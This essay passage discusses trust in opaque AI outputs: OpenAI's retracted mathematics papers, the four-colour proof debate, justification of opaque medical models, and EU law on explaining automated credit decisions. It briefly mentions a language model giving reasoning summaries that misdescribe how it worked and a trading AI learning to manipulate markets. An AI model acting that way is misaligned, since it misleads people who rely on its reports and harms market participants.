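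OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company says it found the problems in its own audit. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error.

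Mathematicians' first judgements varied widely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He is most concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, which are the majority. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one that Lean had verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had begun a new era for mathematics.

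Readers also disagreed about the writing. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he saw were better at citing other people's work, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The proof may still be correct, but even an expert who cares about the problem has not yet learned from it why the result is true.

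Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. This matters far more for results that Lean hasn't verified, since a verified proof stays correct however many other attempts failed. Suppose the model solved 300 problems and wrote convincing but flawed proofs for another 100. If nobody could tell the two kinds apart, a quarter of the apparent successes would be wrong. Readers can't calculate a success rate from the 372 families, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. Willison (2026) had already pointed out that the August release left out how many problems the company had paid to attempt without success.

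OpenAI has published even less about how the model found its proofs. It released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. A summary could help a reader understand a theorem even if it is wrong about how the model found the proof. A language model may describe a method it didn't use, and outsiders can't check by tracing the computation because they don't have the model.

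How a proof was found can matter even when the proof is correct. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The company said that its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and checking it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. A formal proof in Lean can't settle such a dispute, because it contains no record of where its ideas came from.

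### The four-colour proof

Philosophers were arguing about unreadable proofs long before language models existed. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to give bordering countries different colours on any flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer's help. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could remove that country, colour the smaller remaining map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour its neighbours didn't use.

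Other arrangements of countries take much more work to rule out. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one arrangement from a list of well over a thousand. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to confirm that none of these could occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map can exist.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no person could survey this proof, meaning check every step of it. He didn't doubt the theorem, but he argued that mathematicians had accepted it partly because of an experiment, the successful run of a computer program, and that doing so changed what "proof" meant. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. Simon begins with ordinary proofs, then claims to have verified others that are too long to write down. Eventually the Martians accept "Simon says" as a justification.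 Tymoczko granted that people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but he thought both were appeals to authority.

Paul Teller replied that surveyability affects how we check a proof, not whether it is one, so the computer had only given mathematicians a new way of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations and trusted whoever carried them out. If that trust disqualified the four-colour proof, it would disqualify many older proofs too. A surveyable proof can also be wrong. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the same theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

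Later work answered most doubts about correctness. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues produced a simpler proof of the four colour theorem that checks 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Mathematicians could then trust Coq's small kernel, which many people had used for other proofs, instead of programs written specially for this theorem. But Gonthier's proof still checks the 633 arrangements, so it gives readers little more insight into why four colours are enough.

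The difference between confirming a result and seeing why it holds appears even in elementary arithmetic. For example, n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One proof uses the fact that only the remainder of n on division by 6 matters, so testing n = 0 to 5 is enough. The results are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all divisible by 6. This proof is complete, but the result still looks like a coincidence. A second proof writes n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). Among three consecutive whole numbers, one is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, so their product is divisible by 6. The proof checker Lean would accept both proofs, but only the second makes the result unsurprising.

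The plan of the four-colour proof fits into two paragraphs, although nobody can check all its cases by hand. An unreadable proof from a language model may not come with even a plan. If Lean has verified such a proof, a mathematician can be almost certain that the formal statement is true without being able to explain why. Someone may find a readable version later. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory group OpenAI consulted, people still need time to understand the results and fit them into existing knowledge.

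### Decisions without a proof checker

A proof gives normative reasons for accepting a theorem, whatever led someone to write it. Babic and colleagues hope for something similar in medicine and public policy. They would trust a model that nobody can explain if it were reliable and justifiable, and they support this view with two cases based loosely on real systems.

In the first case, a hospital uses a neural network to predict when patients will die. Babic and colleagues base this case on a real system that uses health records to predict death within the next 3 to 12 months, so that doctors can offer palliative care. They think one of the main ethical questions is whether to give patients this information at all. Explaining how the network reached its prediction would not relieve the distress the prediction might cause. In the second case, a model decides who receives donated organs. The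 most important question here is whether the resulting distribution is fair, and answering it requires moral reasons.

They also argue that understanding a system isn't enough for trusting it. Suppose a simple, completely transparent program allocates organs by sensible criteria, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People would trust this program less once they understood it.

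Babic and colleagues draw their main comparison from law. An American appeals court usually takes the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. It doesn't investigate why she actually decided as she did, even if the appeal judges suspect that, as a former prosecutor, she favours the police. In a footnote, Babic and colleagues allow an exception for extreme cases, such as evidence that the judge took a bribe. This exception weakens the comparison with mathematics. A Lean proof by a bribed mathematician would be as good as anyone else's, because Lean's kernel can check all of it. A bribe matters in court because nobody can check a judgement that thoroughly, so people also need some confidence in how the judge reached it.

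Babic and colleagues recognise that moral reasoning has no such checker. They write that we have no "moral microscope" for observing moral facts, and they doubt that anyone should automate justification. Polling people wouldn't help, since a whole population can agree on something as wrong as slavery. They also accept that a decision can have several justifications. In mathematics, nobody can prove both a statement and its negation unless the axioms contradict each other, but an institution can often find equally respectable reasons for a decision and its opposite.

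Babic and colleagues' own example of a kidney queue illustrates the problem. Tom, who is Black, is number 57 of 100 patients. The 50 Black patients are aged 20 to 30 and in good health, while the 50 White patients are aged 50 to 60 and in poor health. The model has given the first 50 places to the White patients. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this could be justified. They are right if the aim is to gain as many healthy years as possible. But elsewhere they discuss a rule of treating the sickest patients first, which might well produce this queue.

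The queue could also be defended as fair because a random process produced it, but that defence depends on evidence that the process was random. A fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first about once in 10^29 draws, so the queue itself is strong reason to doubt that it was. Justifying a decision by the process behind it requires a faithful account of that process, which is hard to get for opaque models.

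The same difficulty can arise when the justification appeals to a rule about outcomes. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The rule still justifies the refusals if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not if the hospital's measure misses more of the illness in Black patients. The hospital would have to find out which is true, and it might do so without examining the model's workings, by following up the patients it refused and counting how many were seriously ill.

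Hospitals can test mortality predictions by waiting. If a model gives 1,000 patients an 80% chance of dying within a year, about 800 of them should die, although the test is less reliable if doctors treat patients differently because of the prediction. Surgeons can likewise count how many transplants succeed. But no count can determine how much weight a patient's age should have against the time he has already waited. Babic and colleagues' proposal depends most on moral argument for decisions like this, and a false justification is hardest to expose there. They admit that institutions can use justifications merely to placate people. Still, if an institution has to state its reasons, others can criticise them and object if it quietly changes them later.

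Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that we should demand explanations for particular decisions and not for every AI system, but he thinks nobody should use machine learning to make a decision that requires an explanation, such as refusing a loan. He argues that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case programmers can write them into an ordinary program.

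Babic and colleagues reply that we may know the considerations without knowing how to weigh them. For example, a law school might agree to consider only college grades and an entrance test, and use machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students. This answers Robbins's claim that machine learning would be redundant, but it does little to defend opaque models, because with two considerations the computer can learn a weighted sum, and the school can publish the weights and give every applicant a faithful explanation.

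## A refused phone contract and the legal duty to explain

If a company in the European Union lets a computer decide something important about a person, it must explain the decision when she asks. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the explanation must contain. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

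### How the case reached the court

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company had told her that certain socio-demographic data about her carried equal weight in the score. It replied that this was enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

In October 2019 a federal court found that CK couldn't understand from this how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it. The city thought the company had met its obligation, even though the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling. She then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

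That court noticed that the company's account didn't fit the outcome. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her because it was too poor. She could understand "equal weight", but the phrase apparently didn't describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

The court appointed an expert to say what a sufficient explanation would contain. The expert said CK should receive the personal data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. All ages from 30 to 39 might earn the same number of points. To let her check the explanation, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

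Suppose the company gave CK 70 points for her age, 10 for her address and 40 for her sex, and required an average of at least 50. Her average would be 40, and those numbers would completely explain the refusal. The expert's list suggests that the real system worked roughly like this. If so, the refusal was opaque because the company kept the details secret, and it was not a-rational.

### What the company has to explain

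The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. These are decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal effects or affect someone just as seriously. It wasn't obvious that Dun & Bradstreet had decided anything, because it had only supplied a score and the phone operator had refused the contract. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court of Justice had settled this in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA. A score counts as an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

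The Court of Justice compared translations of the law to interpret the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words that mean useful, and the Romanian version uses one that means relevant, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. It also noted that the Czech and Polish versions use words for "logic" that can mean "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

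"Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" requires it to be understandable. The Court also wanted people to receive reasons, because they can't properly exercise their GDPR right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

A company therefore can't meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It doesn't have to disclose the whole algorithm, but it must at least make clear which personal data it used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The corresponding paragraph of the English judgment omits those words, but a company can hardly explain the principles it applied to someone's data without saying how it used the data.

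The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true, since otherwise any company could give a false one. The Court of Justice said that she can check her personal data under the general right of access, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the result it gave her and the one it gave the operator. It didn't adopt the expert's list or say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself.

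The company can't refuse to explain just because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much CK may see. The same applies if the explanation contains other people's data, such as a list of their scores. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. This procedure works well when a company is hiding an explanation it knows, but much less well for a neural network that nobody understands, because a judge who receives all the weights is no closer to an explanation than the company was.

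### When nobody can give a true explanation

The judgment doesn't say what should happen if a company has no faithful and understandable explanation to give. The company might hope that a counterfactual explanation will be enough. The Court of Justice said that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result. In the invented example, an address worth 40 points instead of 10 would have raised her average to 50 and got her the contract. A company can make such statements even about a network that nobody understands.

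Cardiff University's post on meaningful explanation supports this approach. It argues that an omission makes an explanation faulty only if it changes which intervention would have worked. By this standard, a counterfactual can be a true explanation of a network's decision. The post adds that a counterfactual's usefulness depends on who receives it, since some mortgage applicants can easily double their down payment but most can't.

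But a company can choose which counterfactual to report. If CK's sex had earned her 70 points instead of 40, her average would also have risen to 50. Dun & Bradstreet could truthfully tell her about the address and leave out that a man with the same data might have got the contract, which would lead her to contest the wrong thing. The Court's remark also comes after its requirement to explain the principles actually applied, and doesn't replace it. A company has a fairly good case that it has met the duty if it reports the effect of changing each kind of data, but a much weaker one if it reports a single change of its own choosing.

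If counterfactuals aren't enough, the duty may prevent the company from using the system for these decisions. The Court didn't ban such systems, but it held that complexity can't relieve a company of the duty to explain. A company that can't explain its network's decisions and keeps using it to make them is therefore breaking the law. It could switch to a simple points table or let an employee decide. Having an employee approve every result from the network probably wouldn't help, because the company would still be drawing strongly on the score.

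In practice, companies may not meet the duty. More than five years after the final Austrian ruling in CK's favour, the courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. The Court of Justice then interpreted the law but left the Vienna court to decide the dispute. A company with a network that no one can explain could also send customers a plausible rationalisation. CK's court became suspicious because the information she received contradicted the refusal, and a more careful company would avoid such a contradiction.

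### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". They request these from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and took the decision.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
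|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Made by automated means alone | Based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person decides |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

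The high-risk systems are those listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Article 86 excludes the listed systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still rely mainly on the GDPR. Article 86 adds more for a bank customer when an employee looks at the customer's score and then decides for herself.

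The wording of Article 86 makes it easier to satisfy in one respect. The bank could say that its employee refused the loan mainly because the system rated the customer as a high risk, and partly because of her existing debts. This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the system gave that rating. Courts may decide that an explanation must include that reason to be "meaningful". If they don't, a bank could comply with Article 86 even if the rating was a-rational.

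It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems. These now start on 2 December 2027. The obligations for high-risk AI in regulated products start in 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also gives 2027 and 2028 as the new dates.

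Article 86 may have applied since August, because it is outside the chapter that contains those obligations. But it covers only high-risk systems, which that chapter defines. If the delay extends to those definitions, Article 86 will cover no systems before December 2027. For now, a refused customer would be unwise to rely on it.

### Reasons as a form of respect

Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that a public authority using a score should give reasons, even if the score is accurate. Authorities already use algorithms to rate visa applicants and to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Acting without giving reasons treats a person as a mere object of the state's power, rather than as someone who can think about what it does to her.

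They are concerned with "inscrutable" algorithms, meaning those whose predictions nobody can independently verify on receiving them. An algorithm that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend if released on bail is one example. Face recognition doesn't count, because officials can compare the faces themselves, even though the network may be as hard to explain as any other.

Some scholars reply that it is enough to explain how programmers designed the algorithm. Sarid and Ben-Zvi ask us to imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and won't say why. She explains only who appointed her, under which laws, and what she does to avoid bias. All of this may be true and reassuring, but the applicant still doesn't know why the official refused the benefit.

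Another objection is that an algorithm's accuracy is a good reason to rely on it. Lawyers accept such indirect reasons when the evidence doesn't favour any option and an authority has to choose. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that an algorithm's prediction is different because the authority acts on direct reasons from the algorithm without passing them on. This assumes that there are reasons behind the prediction. If the prediction is a-rational, the authority may have none to pass on. The applicant still gets no reasons, so Sarid and Ben-Zvi's main complaint stands, but in that case nobody is hiding reasons from her.

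They think the loss of reasons is a real drawback, but that better predictions will often outweigh it, so they don't conclude that authorities should stop using these algorithms.

The sociologist Max Weber called the modern world disenchanted, because people believe they could find out how anything around them works if they wanted to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi fear that widespread decisions by inscrutable algorithms could reverse this, so that citizens experience the state as a mysterious force even though it runs on calculation. They say nobody could understand these algorithms' predictions even with unlimited time. The successful analysis of the network that adds by turning is a reason to doubt that this is always true, but most people refused a benefit won't have a research team to help them.

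### Whether only the stated reasons matter

The inner causes of human officials' decisions are hidden too, as Zerilli and his colleagues pointed out in arguing against a double standard for humans and AI. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that those causes are legally irrelevant, because a description of an official's brain contains nothing that counts for or against her decision. They argue that the law instead requires her motivating reasons, which people can usually state but inscrutable algorithms can't.

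Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, agree that the law requires reasons rather than an account of brain processes, but they don't think these have to be the reasons that motivated the decision. Others can't observe an official's real motives, which may have nothing to do with what makes the decision lawful. If someone challenges the decision, she has to give the institution's reasons, not her own. An AI system that gives equally good reasons would therefore meet the same standard, whatever produced its decision. Slosser and Olsen add that people tend to invent reasons afterwards, which they say is one of the main reasons the law requires decisions that others can review.

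Slosser and Olsen are right that good motives can't make an unlawful decision lawful. Evidence that people confabulate also gives their argument some support, and suggests that Sarid and Ben-Zvi trust people's own accounts too much. But Slosser and Olsen go too far when they say that only the quality of the stated reasons matters.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi discuss a 2019 case in which the US Supreme Court reviewed the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The government said it needed the answers to enforce voting rights. That would have been a respectable reason, but the court rejected the explanation because the evidence showed that it was contrived. The Court of Justice likewise asked for the principles "actually applied" rather than the best available defence of CK's score.

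False reasons can also harm the person who receives them. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had rejected her for an unstable income, she might spend months collecting payslips, which wouldn't change a score that really depended on her address. Reasons help her contest the decision only if they are connected to what produced it, or if the company will reverse the decision when its stated reasons turn out to be wrong.

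### Intent and causation

Courts also ask for explanations when they decide who is liable for harm. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that much of American law will stop working if AI systems make decisions that nobody can explain. Suppose a firm sets a trading program to maximise profit, and the program learns to manipulate the market. A claim of manipulation generally requires proof that someone meant to influence prices. The firm meant only to make money, and a program has no intentions, so perhaps nobody is liable.

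An American who challenges a neutral-looking government policy as unconstitutional discrimination has to show that officials intended to discriminate. If a judge relies on a program that reproduces racial bias from past sentencing decisions, the defendant may find no evidence of intent. The challenge could then fail before any expert has examined the program.

To decide causation, a court may need to know which information changed the AI's decision. In one of Bathaee's examples, an investor's AI buys shares in a company that has lied about a research project. To win damages for fraud, the investor has to show that it relied on the lie. An expert can test this by changing the information about the project and seeing whether the AI still buys, but only if the investor has kept a copy of the AI as it was on the day of the purchase. A lender that may have to explain a refusal later has the same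 reason to keep old versions of its model.

Bathaee distinguishes strong black boxes from weak ones. Nobody can find out how a strong black box reached a decision, which information settled it, or even which inputs matter most. Experts can experiment on a weak one to get a rough ranking of its inputs. He says these are idealisations, and few systems can be strong black boxes in his sense if an expert can run them repeatedly on altered inputs. His most pessimistic conclusions depend on the strong kind. The weak kind is still a problem, because a factor that ranks fourth overall may have decided a particular case.

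Bathaee is also too pessimistic about foreseeability. American negligence law generally limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and he argues that not even an AI's creators can foresee what it will do. But the defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm, not each step that leads to it, as a legal textbook he quotes explains. The owner of a profit-seeking trading program can foresee that it might manipulate prices without knowing which trades it will make.

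Bathaee rejects a general transparency requirement because it could effectively ban useful kinds of AI and burden small companies with compliance costs. He also rejects making owners pay for all harm regardless of fault, which he thinks wouldn't encourage precautions because owners can't guard against effects they can't predict. But owners can take some general precautions, such as testing a program for longer or limiting what it may do.

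He proposes a sliding scale. If an AI only advises a person, courts should focus on what that person intended and could foresee. If it acts alone, it should be easier to hold its owner liable, and courts should give more weight to poor design, weak limits and careless monitoring. An owner could then be liable even for an a-rational decision, because the court would judge how the owner built and supervised the system.

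### Opacity and legitimacy

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) gives a political reason for the duty to explain. He calls power legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe it is exercised rightfully. If they can't see why a system refused them, even a correct refusal looks arbitrary, and they may not accept the system's authority. Abiri therefore calls opacity "a legitimacy defect" and not merely an engineering problem. He cites research which found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority explains them in a way that shows neutrality and respect.

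The argument also applies to private companies. According to Abiri, social media gave people many more ways to speak and organise, but people still questioned why a few firms should decide what others could see. They can question a credit agency's power in the same way if nobody knows what its scores depend on, even if the scores are accurate.

Where explaining every output isn't feasible, Abiri suggests that organisations publish stable principles stating what a system is meant to do and what it won't do, send short letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and give people a predictable way to have those decisions reconsidered. Published principles can be accurate even if the network is inexplicable. For example, a bank can promise not to use customers' postcodes, and an auditor can check that the network never receives them.

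The letters are a bigger problem. If nobody can explain a particular refusal, the company can truthfully describe the system's purpose and the data it used, but any specific reason it adds is a guess. Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe, so a convincing false letter might increase legitimacy as much as a true one.

A human reviewer can avoid this problem by deciding the case afresh. An employee of the phone operator could check whether CK had paid her earlier bills on time and decide on that basis whether to offer her the contract. CK would then have reasons she could examine and dispute, though she still wouldn't know why the computer had turned her down.
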